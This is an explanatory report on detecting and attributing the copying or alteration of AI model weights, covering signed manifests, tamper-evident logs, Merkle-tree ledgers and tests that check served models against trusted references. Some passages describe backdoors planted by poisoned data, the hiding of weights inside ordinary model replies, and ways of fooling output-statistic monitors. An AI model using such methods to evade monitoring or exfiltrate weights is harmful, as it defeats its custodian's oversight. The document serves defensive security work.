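# Detecting and attributing unauthorised copying or modification of AI model weights

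## What must be proved when weights are copied or changed

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect weights and counts every learned parameter of a model among them. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who can read the files can copy them, and anyone who can write to them can change how the model behaves. In this field, detection means showing afterwards that someone copied or changed the weights without permission, and attribution means showing who did it.

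Weights are worth stealing because the thief gets the result of training without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only a computer and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The custodian, the organisation responsible for guarding the weights, can then no longer monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does.

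### The files and their variants

A single model exists in many legitimate copies, including backups, the files on the servers that handle users' requests, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save many times during training. The size of each copy is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each weight takes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which would take nearly four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. RAND expects files of this size to make unauthorised duplication easier to monitor or prevent.

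Rounding can shrink the files, though. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 (two bytes) reduces the two-terabyte model to about 500 gigabytes. In *modelDNA*, which describes their tool for tracing which models descend from which, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report that a model with seven billion weights is a download of roughly 15 gigabytes, while a version of Mistral-7B at about four bits per weight takes 4.4 gigabytes. They also measured how much of the original survives the rounding. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction and 0 means that they have nothing in common, the rounded copy scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

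Fine-tuning, the other common change, means training a finished model further on a smaller body of material, for instance to make it follow instructions. This can change the weights even less than rounding does. Bin Adil and Aamir found a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 that scored 0.9998 against its parent. Models made in either way are derived models. Both methods are cheap, so a thief can readily produce a file that matches none of the custodian's files but is still, for practical purposes, the custodian's model.

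### Copying and altering leave different evidence

Information security treats secrecy and authenticity as separate goals, called confidentiality and integrity. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) place the theft of weights under confidentiality and secret changes to a model under integrity. They think government and industry neglect integrity. They divide such changes into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One example of subversion is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

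Unauthorised modification and copying leave evidence in different places. Modification changes the weights, so anyone with a correct earlier version can detect it by comparing the two. Copying leaves the original weights unchanged, so examining them cannot reveal that a copy exists. The evidence is in the custodian's systems (a login, a file read, a burst of outgoing traffic) or in the copy itself, if it is found. If the thief leaves no record in those systems and runs the model in private, investigators will have no evidence of the copying.

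Any count of known thefts is therefore a minimum. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Alper, reporting for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, also wrote that few cases of weight theft are known. The article covered letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to illegally access their weights. The small number of known cases may mean that thefts are rare, that custodians miss them, or that custodians do not disclose them.

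Comparison is easier, and its basic tool is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and no one can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The method works the same way on a two-terabyte file. A custodian who records a checkpoint's hash today can recompute it next year to learn whether even one bit has changed, but not how much changed or why. Hashes are also of limited use in detecting theft. A matching hash identifies a suspect file as an exact copy, but rounding, fine-tuning or even saving the weights in another format produces a different hash, so a mismatch does not rule out copying.

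A recorded hash helps only if an attacker cannot replace it along with the file. To prevent this, the custodian can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the hash, and publish a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Suppose a hospital downloads a model from a website that an attacker controls. The attacker can swap the file and publish a new hash beside it, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new file without the secret key, so the hospital's check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved this exact file, but not that the person was honest or authorised to use the key, or that the model was sound when it was signed.

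It is difficult to prove that a model's weights were sound to begin with. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for attacks on integrity. The attacker plants text where a developer will collect it, and the developer's training run builds the backdoor into the weights. They cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Such a model passes a hash check from the day of its release, because no clean version ever existed to compare it with.

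### Distillation takes behaviour and leaves the weights in place

Public argument about stolen models is often about distillation rather than copied weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one, a standard technique according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains the new model to answer in the same way. The suspect model is therefore one that the stronger model's owner never trained. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, notes that such queries are enough to replicate what a model does without its parameters or training data.

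In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say that the campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use. The campaigns they describe took model outputs through accounts and intermediaries, which requires no access to weight files.

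Signs of distillation appear in usage records, for example accounts that run around the clock or new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. Bin Adil and Aamir say that neither their tool nor any other method that works on weights can detect distillation, because the student model has no numerical link to its teacher. Two models with unrelated weights may therefore still be teacher and student, and proof of distillation does not show that anyone stole weights.

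### Five findings that need separate proof

An accusation that someone stole or tampered with a model can include up to five claims: someone gained access to the weights; a copy left the custodian's systems (exfiltration); someone altered a file or a running model; a suspect model descends from the original (lineage); and a particular person or organisation was responsible (actor attribution). Evidence that proves one of these claims may not prove the others.

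Halden, a company, keeps a two-terabyte model on a storage server. Its records show that an engineer's account read every weight file at three in the morning. The records prove that the account accessed the files, but not that any data left Halden's systems, because the program that loads the model to answer users also reads every file in full.

The next day Halden finds that two terabytes went out overnight to a rented server abroad. Investigators get into that server and find files whose hashes match Halden's, which shows that a copy was taken. Halden's own files still match their recorded hashes, so the originals were not altered.

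A week later, a hash check shows that the model file on one of the machines serving Halden's customers has changed. A saboteur or a failing disk could have changed it, or a colleague may have installed an update and forgotten to record it. Whatever the cause, the failed check is not evidence of where any other company's model came from.

Six months later, a rival named Corvin releases a model whose weights resemble Halden's far more closely than those of unrelated models do. This gives Halden grounds for a lineage finding if it can resolve two problems. The resemblance doesn't show which model came first, so Halden needs dated records to show that its own did. Halden must also rule out that both models descend from a third that anyone can download. Even then, Halden would not know who took the weights. Corvin may have bought them from a broker or found them on a public site, and someone may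 have stolen the password of the engineer whose account read the files. If Halden had put a different mark in each server's copy, the mark in Corvin's model could identify the server the copy came from, but not the person who took it.

Real disputes have differed in what had to be proved. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model named Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed it was an internal model made public by an employee of a business partner. The partner had legitimate early access to the model. The same survey describes Llama3-V, which its makers derived from another team's openly released model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper attribution. Those weights were already public, so the wrong was a breach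 of licence and there was no exfiltration to prove. The makers acknowledged the breach and withdrew the model.

In both cases, someone who knew the facts confirmed them. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and without such a confirmation the case rested on statistical evidence.

### How to read a statistical match

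The group had measured how widely certain weights scatter in each layer of the two models and compared the resulting curves. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 would mean that the curves rise and fall in perfect step. This figure can't be interpreted on its own, because models with similar designs may produce similar curves without any common ancestry. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their own tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from a given model, and they hold that the method supports no stronger claim.

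The false positive rate is how often a test flags an innocent model. A test that flags 10 out of 1,000 innocent models has a rate of 1%. Bin Adil and Aamir tried their tool on 107 pairs of models from different families and got no false positives, which they interpret as no errors at this scale. They were right to limit the claim, because a test with a true rate of 2.7% would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent comparisons. Even a low rate can produce many false positives when a test is run on many models. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and a test with a rate of only 0.1% would wrongly flag about 2,900 models if it were run on that many innocent ones.

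The p-value of a single result is the probability of a match at least that strong if the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's. Suppose an owner has hidden a secret pattern of 20 yes-or-no marks in a model, and an unrelated model would match each mark half the time, independently of the others. If a suspect model matches 18 of the 20, the p-value is the probability of matching 18 or more by chance, which is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002 (one in 5,000).

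The 1 in 5,000 figure is the chance that an independently trained model would match this well, not the chance that the suspect model is independently trained. An owner who checks 10,000 independently trained models should expect about two to match this well, so without other evidence there is little reason to believe that a matching model was copied. The figure also depends on the coin-toss assumption. If independently trained models tend to agree with the marks more than half the time, perhaps because their developers used much of the same public text, the true p-value is larger than the calculated one.

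### Where the evidence might come from

There are four main views of where good evidence comes from. The first relies on the custodian's records of access and transfer, provided that no one can alter them undetected. The second relies on comparing the file or the running model with a trusted reference, which is a copy or hash that everyone accepts as correct. The third, more ambitious, relies on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software and weights that a machine has loaded, or a mathematical proof replaces that statement. The fourth relies on finding a watermark or fingerprint in the suspect model. The owner adds a watermark deliberately, while a fingerprint is a feature that the original already had and that derived models tend to keep.

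For all four, detectable traces may not be enough. The company that keeps the records may prefer to keep a theft secret, a resemblance between two models does not identify the thief, and even an identified culprit may be beyond the reach of any court.

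## Keeping records that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

When a thief keeps a copied model private, the custodian's own records may be the only evidence of the theft. Those who rely on such records argue that the custodian must start keeping them in advance. Unless a program records when a copy was made, which account made it and where it went, nobody can work out those details later from the weights.

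Other evidence also depends on earlier records, such as a trusted reference from before a file changed or dated proof that a watermark is older than a rival's model. Records can also help clear an innocent person. If Halden logged which machine made the 3 a.m. read, and the engineer had never used that machine, a stolen password becomes the more likely explanation.

Ordinary logs are weak evidence because an administrator can edit them. An intruder who obtains an administrator's rights can copy the weights and then delete the lines that recorded the copying. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do, where agents are language models that act through other software. In June 2026 he read the official documentation of eleven tools that trace agents and found none that uses cryptography to reveal changes to stored records. The closest he found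 among cloud services was a feature of Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs requests made to Amazon's systems. The feature signs hashes of the log files. A tamper-evident log extends this idea, so that later editing or deleting an entry creates a detectable mismatch.

### Linking each entry to the one before

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Suppose the first three entries in Halden's log are a completed backup, a login by the engineer's account and that account's read of the weight files. The logging program hashes entry 1 to get link 1. It then hashes entry 2 together with link 1 to get link 2, and entry 3 together with link 2 to get link 3, so link 3 depends on all three entries. If someone later edits entry 3 to name a different account, link 3 and every link after it change. Anyone who saved link 3 or a later link before the edit can recompute the chain and see that it no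 longer matches.

The chain does not stop an intruder who can rewrite the whole log. He can change entry 3, recompute every later link and leave a log with no internal contradiction. To catch him, the custodian needs either a secret the intruder does not have or a copy of a link stored where the intruder cannot reach it.

### Replacing the key after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, describes a log protected by a secret key. The design is for a machine that an attacker might capture and that only occasionally contacts a trusted machine. The two machines share a starting key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and permanently erases the old one.

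If an intruder takes over the logging machine just after entry 500, he finds key 501 and can compute all the later keys from it. He can't recover key 500 or any earlier key, because reversing the hash is infeasible. To rewrite entry 300 he would need key 300, which no longer exists on that machine. He could delete everything after entry 299, but then he could not write a valid new entry 300 or a valid closing entry. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every key and detect the damage when the two machines next connect. If the intruder arrives before the logging machine has erased key 500, he can also forge entry 500.

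The design also encrypts each entry with a separate key, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read some types of entry without letting the auditor change any. This would suit an AI company, whose access logs contain the names of staff and unreleased models.

According to Schneier and Kelsey, no method can protect log entries written after an intruder takes over a machine, because the intruder then controls what it writes. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires write-once media, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

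They also say that their scheme is of interest only where the logging machine cannot send every entry to a trusted machine immediately. Machines in a data centre usually can, and an intruder on Halden's storage server cannot alter entries it has already sent. But the company then has to trust the receiving machine and the people who run it, one of whom may be the thief.

### Proving what the log contains

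Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) drops the assumption that the machine keeping the log is honest. In their design, auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular entries are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier state. A hash chain could support both checks, but an auditor would have to recompute nearly a million links to confirm an early entry in a log of a million. Crosby and Wallach instead use a version of the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs.

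For a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and the other four give H56 and H78. It hashes these in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes those two to get a single value called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor holds the root and Halden wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log. Halden hands over entry 3 and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get H3 and combines it with H4 to get H34. Combining H12 with H34 gives H1234, and combining that with H5678 should give the root. If it does, entry 3 is in the log, unchanged and in third place. The auditor does not need to read the other seven entries.

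A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, which the program computed from H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and Halden supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor combines H1234 with H56 and checks the result against the old root. He then combines H56 with H78, combines H1234 with the result, and checks that against the new root. If both match, the first six entries have not changed.

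Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof needs three hashes in a log of eight entries and 20 in a log of a million, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach report that their version handled more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second, so hashing already required only modest computation in 2009.

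### Giving the latest hash to outsiders

These proofs do little to expose a rewrite if the auditor never saved an earlier root. Halden could change entry 3, rebuild the whole tree and offer valid proofs for the false version. To prevent this, Halden can regularly send the latest root to witnesses, outside parties who store it with the time they received it. A root takes only 32 bytes and does not contain the entries. If Halden sends one every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite a new entry without contradicting a witness's record.

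A dishonest logger could instead keep two trees and send one root to an auditor and a different one to a customer. Each would receive valid proofs, and neither would detect the deception until they compared roots. Schneier and Kelsey describe a related safeguard in which several logging machines exchange their latest hashes, and each records the others' hashes in its own log. An intruder who takes over one machine then can't rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the hashes stored on the others. The safeguard depends on the machines being under separate control, because one administrator in charge of all of them could alter every log.

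The best-known use of this method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) pointed out that Certificate Transparency uses the Merkle trees that Crosby and Wallach describe. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites the system as proof that such logs work at internet scale.

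Certificate Transparency logs are public, so website owners can search them for certificates they never requested. Logs of access to weights lack this check, because a company will not publish who read its weights and when. Its witnesses can confirm that nobody changed the log, but they cannot search it for false entries.

### What a log for weights should hold

How strong the log must be depends on which thieves the custodian expects. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the five levels of defence in RAND's report on securing weights. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth should plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable institutions. From the third level up, the custodian must assume that a thief may be one of its own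 administrators, so nobody who can read the weights should also control the log.

The most direct evidence of copying is a record of every read of every checkpoint, including the backups. An account name and a time are seldom enough to explain a read, so Halden's entry for the 3 a.m. read should also give the machine, the checkpoint's hash, the number of bytes read and the task that needed the file. If a server made the read while starting up, investigators will find a matching task. If they find none, they have a reason to look at the network.

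The log also needs to record how much data leaves each machine and the total across all machines. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For Halden's two-terabyte model, each server would send 200 megabytes, which might not stand out on any one machine. A thief could also leak the weights slowly over months or years, but by then the model may have lost its value.

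Approvals matter more for alteration. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each new deployment and that someone independently checks that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. The log should show who approved the deployment, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave. With such records, Halden could have told whether the changed file on its customer-facing machine was an update that a colleague forgot to mention.

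Finally, the log should record the ancestry of each checkpoint, meaning which earlier checkpoint it came from and what happened in between. Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record of one training step could contain:

- the weights before and after the step, and the gradients (the calculated directions in which to adjust them)
- the internal state of the optimiser, the program that makes the adjustments
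- the training settings, the random seeds and the batch of training data
- the loss, a measure of the model's error

They expect such records to create major storage problems, and the arithmetic supports them. If Halden trained its model in 100,000 steps and saved the weights after each one, the weights alone would take up 200 petabytes. Saving a 32-byte hash at each step would take 3.2 megabytes, but a hash can only confirm a copy that someone has kept, not rebuild a lost checkpoint. A workable compromise is to store full checkpoints at intervals and hashes for every step. Halden could then prove that a stored checkpoint is genuine but could not inspect the weights at the steps in between.

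Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to sign a record of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. Developers already tend to save the loss at each checkpoint, which can reveal crude sabotage. For example, adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump away from the recorded values, but a carefully built backdoor might not.

Developers do not yet have a general standard for doing all this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) find no framework for integrity comparable to RAND's for theft, and they ask the American standards agency NIST to write voluntary frameworks. They also concede that many of the measures they recommend would slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

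### Ledgers for models and for each change in the weights

Rinberg and colleagues propose two Merkle trees for a company that runs a model for users. The "model ledger" has a leaf for each checkpoint, and the "inference ledger" has a leaf for each exchange with a user (inference means running a trained model to produce answers). In their wider design, the server that connects the model to its users logs each question and answer, the exact model release, the code version and the random seed, the number that determines the chance element in the model's choice of words.

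When the machine running the model loads a checkpoint or an exchange into memory, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. A secretly swapped model would have no matching entry. A separate logging device signs the hashes with a key that no other machine holds. Every system that uses the ledgers also keeps its own list of the hashes it has encountered and periodically checks that they are still in the ledgers. To remove an entry unnoticed, an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once.

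The inference ledger is needed because an attacker who controls the machine running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies while the volume of traffic stays normal. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model this way in about a day if the service sends out roughly a terabyte daily. Investigators can look for the hidden data by replaying a random sample of the logged exchanges, which requires an accurate log. Ledgers are a suggested way to protect that log, but the paper's experiments test the replay method, not the ledgers.

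Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, deals with models whose weights keep changing after release because they go on learning from use. An outside validator who approved the model in January may be dealing with a different one in March. Nagaraj proposes a "Merkle Weight Chain", which, despite its name, is a chain and not a tree. With W_t for the weights after update t, B_t for the batch of data behind the update and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, each link is

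h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_{t−1} ‖ Hash(B_t)).

The first link in the chain is the hash of the approved weights. Each later link depends on the current weights, the data that produced them and the whole history before them. The validator keeps the latest link. If the owner later substitutes different weights for an earlier update, the recomputed chain will end in a different value from the one the validator kept. The owner also reports the time and a measure of how much the model's answers to a fixed set of questions have changed.

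The formula includes the full weights W_t, so anyone who wants to recompute a link needs all of them, and checking the complete chain still means storing every version of the model. The owner could avoid most of this storage by hashing the weights first and putting that hash in the formula instead. The validator could then check the links from a few dozen bytes per update, and would need the full weights only for an update in dispute.

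### False entries and missing entries

All these methods can show that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true when written or that the program recorded everything that happened. If a compromised storage server records the theft of a checkpoint as a routine backup, the false entry goes into the Merkle tree, witnesses store the new root, and every later proof succeeds.

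Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their design, which assumes correct logging from the start. An attacker might send out answers without logging them, or log the answer the model would normally have given and send the user something else. In either case, the ledger would pass all its checks, and replaying the logged exchanges would reveal nothing wrong.

The evaluation of NovaFabric shows that a system can detect tampering with its records and still leave them incomplete. The system detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, and it recorded every model call he expected. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence that his ten test scenarios called for, because it does not yet record some categories of event. He also states that someone who controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will catch.

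Nagaraj considers an owner who hides updates to avoid a new review. An owner who computes the hashes can keep reporting an old chain while running different weights, so the validator can check only how the model behaves. Nagaraj proves that any such measurement, however fine, will miss some small changes to the weights, and concludes that periodic direct inspection remains necessary. The proof does not establish how large those changes can be, so it leaves open whether any would be harmful.

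### Checking the log against other evidence

Defenders of custodian records reply that nobody should rely on a single log. One remedy is to count outgoing data on a separate network device that the storage server's administrators cannot control. If the server's log shows 40 gigabytes of transfers overnight and the counter shows 2,040, two terabytes are missing from the log. This works well against a thief in a hurry, but a patient one could send out Halden's model over 200 days at ten gigabytes a day. For a service that sends out a terabyte daily, that is 1% of traffic and could pass for normal variation. If he first shrank the model to 500 gigabytes by rounding its weights, he would need to send only 2.5 gigabytes a day. A network counter also misses a copy that someone carries out of the building on a drive.

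The separate logging device that Rinberg and colleagues suggest protects the signing key from an intruder on the machine that runs the model. But if the device relies on that machine to report what it has sent, it will sign false reports too. If all outgoing traffic has to pass through the device, it can record what actually leaves. Rinberg and colleagues would also block any outgoing message that has no matching question from a user. The device then becomes the most valuable target in the building, and whoever maintains it can defeat the log.

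Comparing records can reveal missing entries. Each time one of Halden's servers starts up, the storage server should log a read, the starting server should log a load, and both entries should refer to a checkpoint in the model ledger. A read without a matching load is a reason to investigate, as is a load without approval. To hide one theft, an intruder has to falsify several logs consistently. Comparison does not help if one administrator can write to all the logs, or if the theft leaves no entry in any of them.

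Each machine can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that an intruder who switches off logging for an hour leaves a visible gap. Nagaraj likewise treats an unusually long period without reported updates as a warning sign. Halden could also test its log by reading a checkpoint 100 times by various routes and counting how many of the reads appear. This would reveal gaps like NovaFabric's, but it would do little to detect an intruder who suppresses only his own entries.

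Even a complete and accurate log of reads can miss a theft, because every machine that runs a model has to load its weights. An intruder who controls such a machine can wait for it to start normally and load them, then copy them from its memory. The storage server logs only a genuine read for an approved task, and all the ledgers match. The custodian then has to look for evidence of the theft in the data the machine sends out or in a log of the commands it ran, and the intruder may control that log.

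## Comparing the file and the running model with a trusted reference

Alteration is easier to detect than copying because the custodian still holds the altered weights and can compare them with a correct version. The comparison works even if the custodian does not know how the intruder got in and the intruder erased every log.

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about poisoned training data and consider direct changes to the weights easy to detect. For example, if an attacker cripples a model by setting many of its weights to zero, the zeros are easy to see. They are more concerned that an attacker could train a poisoned version elsewhere and replace the real model with it. The replacement may do well in every ordinary test, but its hash will not match the original's, so they recommend signing checkpoints and checking them at each stage of development.

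These comparisons assume that the reference is sound. They are easiest to make on a stored file, harder once a machine has loaded the weights, and harder still for a customer who sees only the model's answers.

### Signing a list of files

A large model is usually stored as several files. Halden's two-terabyte model might fill 400 files of five gigabytes each, with a few small files that describe the architecture and determine how the model splits text into tokens. An attacker can change the model's behaviour by editing one of the small files, without changing any weights.

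The usual solution is a manifest, a list of every file's name and hash, which the custodian signs as a whole. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could delete a file or mix files from two versions of the model, and every remaining signature would still be valid.

To check the model, a program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes every file, compares the hashes with those listed in the manifest, and looks for missing or extra files. At two gigabytes per second, reading Halden's model takes about 17 minutes.

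The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models in this way. The signature and manifest sit in a separate file beside the model, so publishers can keep existing file formats. They can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. In 2025 NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue under this specification.

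A signature protects users only if their software requires one. If the hospital's software accepts unsigned models, an attacker can replace the files and leave the signature out. The software also has to check that the model is the expected version. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older release that has a known flaw but a genuine signature.

### Finding out what changed

A failed check against a manifest identifies the files that differ. To learn more, the custodian needs a full trusted copy and not just its hashes. Suppose Halden's check fails on file 212. Halden can subtract the trusted weights from the suspect ones and look at the pattern:

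- One wildly different weight suggests a failing disk.
- Small differences throughout several layers suggest further training.
- Thousands of new zeros suggest pruning, which means removing weights, often to make a model cheaper to run.

None of these patterns proves an attack, because Halden's own staff also train and prune models. The subtraction also doesn't show how the model will now behave. Halden may learn that 40 million weights changed slightly and still not know whether the model now has a backdoor. But it can restore the trusted copy at once without answering that question.

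### Weights change after loading

When a server starts up, it copies the weights from storage into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). The loading program should hash the weights as it loads them, because if it hashes the file first and then reads it again to load it, an intruder can swap the file between the two reads.

Even a careful check at loading verifies the weights only at that moment, and a server may then run for weeks without reloading them. An intruder who can write to its memory can change the model while the file in storage still matches the manifest. Restarting the server loads clean weights from the file and erases the evidence of the change from memory.

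A very small change to a model's weights can matter. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the least significant bit turns it into about 0.504. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that faults induced in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation GPU cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1% in the worst case. An owner would soon notice such a failure, so the result is better evidence that memory faults can sabotage a model than that they can plant a hidden backdoor. The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a flipped one.

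The custodian can also hash the weights in memory at intervals, but the hash of the file will often be the wrong reference because loading programs may round the weights, rearrange them and divide them among several GPUs. To get the right reference, Halden would have to load the model on a trusted machine with the same settings and hash the weights in memory there.

Hourly checks would catch a lasting change within an hour, but would miss an intruder who alters the weights for ten minutes and restores them before the next check. If Halden instead checks at a random moment each hour, and the intruder alters the weights for ten minutes of every hour, each check has a one in six chance of catching the intruder. The chance of escaping 12 independent checks is (5/6)¹², or about 11%.

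However, an intruder who controls the whole machine can make it report the correct hash whatever its memory contains. Halden could use hardware that signs its own report, or ignore the reports and examine the answers the machine sends out.

### Testing a model through its answers

Customers often see only a model's answers, and a provider can advertise one model but serve a cheaper or altered one under the same name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking models that run on other people's machines, describes two cases in which a service did not behave as its users expected. In the first, Moonshot AI compared outside providers' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own reference version. Some were only 61–72% similar to the reference in how they called other software. In the second, a bug at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and kept the service from choosing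 the most likely tokens, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The Anthropic case shows that even a serious difference in output may have an innocent cause.

A customer who wants to test a provider's model against a trusted copy has to compare many answers, because two unmodified copies will often answer the same question differently. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one partly by chance.

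Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers to the same questions from the provider and from a trusted copy, and measure how similar the texts are. If both run the same model, a provider's answer should resemble a trusted answer about as much as two trusted answers resemble each other. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, has this form when squared:

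MMD² = (average similarity among trusted answers) + (average similarity among provider answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

If all three averages are 0.30, the result is zero. If the average between the groups is 0.22 and the other two are still 0.30, the result is 0.16. The tester must then estimate how often chance alone would produce a value that large. This test needs only the text of the answers.

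Zhu and colleagues take one answer per question from the provider and typically 100 from the trusted model. They use the trusted model's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its positions should spread evenly over many questions. If the positions bunch together, the provider is probably running a different model.

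These tests can miss small changes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues report that their ranking test could not reliably distinguish a model stored at eight bits per weight from the original. A dishonest provider may also be able to imitate the expected statistics. Karvonen and colleagues tried this against a simpler test, which uses the trusted model to calculate how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. They adjusted the randomness setting of a four-bit model until its average matched the original's, and the test then did little better than chance. They argue that other tests of overall statistics share this weakness, but their experiment covers only the simpler test.

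### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A checker who knows the random seed can remove most of this freedom, because a trusted copy with the same question, settings and seed should choose almost the same tokens.

The match is not perfect, because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server changes the order depending on how many requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, which asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

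Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points in this map had only one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%. Most of the variation in the OpenAI test therefore probably came from conditions on the servers, not from the way models choose words.

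Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference, to tolerate these small differences. The checker gives the trusted copy the question and the provider's whole answer. At each position in the answer, the trusted copy uses the preceding text to score every possible token. Because the preceding text is always the provider's own, one early difference does not disrupt the rest of the comparison.

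The checker then uses the seed to recreate the random number that the provider's software should have added to each score. For token i, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The token with the highest total wins. The divergence is the winner's total minus the total of the token the provider actually sent.

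Suppose the text so far is "The river flows into the", and the trusted copy gives "sea" a score of 2.0, "lake" 1.5 and "bay" 0.3. With the temperature at 1, the seed adds 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.5, so the trusted copy picks "lake". The divergence is zero if the provider also sent "lake", 0.3 if it sent "sea" and 1.9 if it sent "bay". When two totals are almost equal, rounding differences can change the winner, but the divergence is then tiny.

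A single token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the divergences over many tokens, first capping the largest so that a few extreme values don't dominate. It flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from the averages of honest runs on trusted machines.

### How much text a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 2,000 prompts and, for each model, collected about a million tokens of output from each of nine setups. Some setups ran the model correctly but on different GPUs or software, and others contained a deliberate error.

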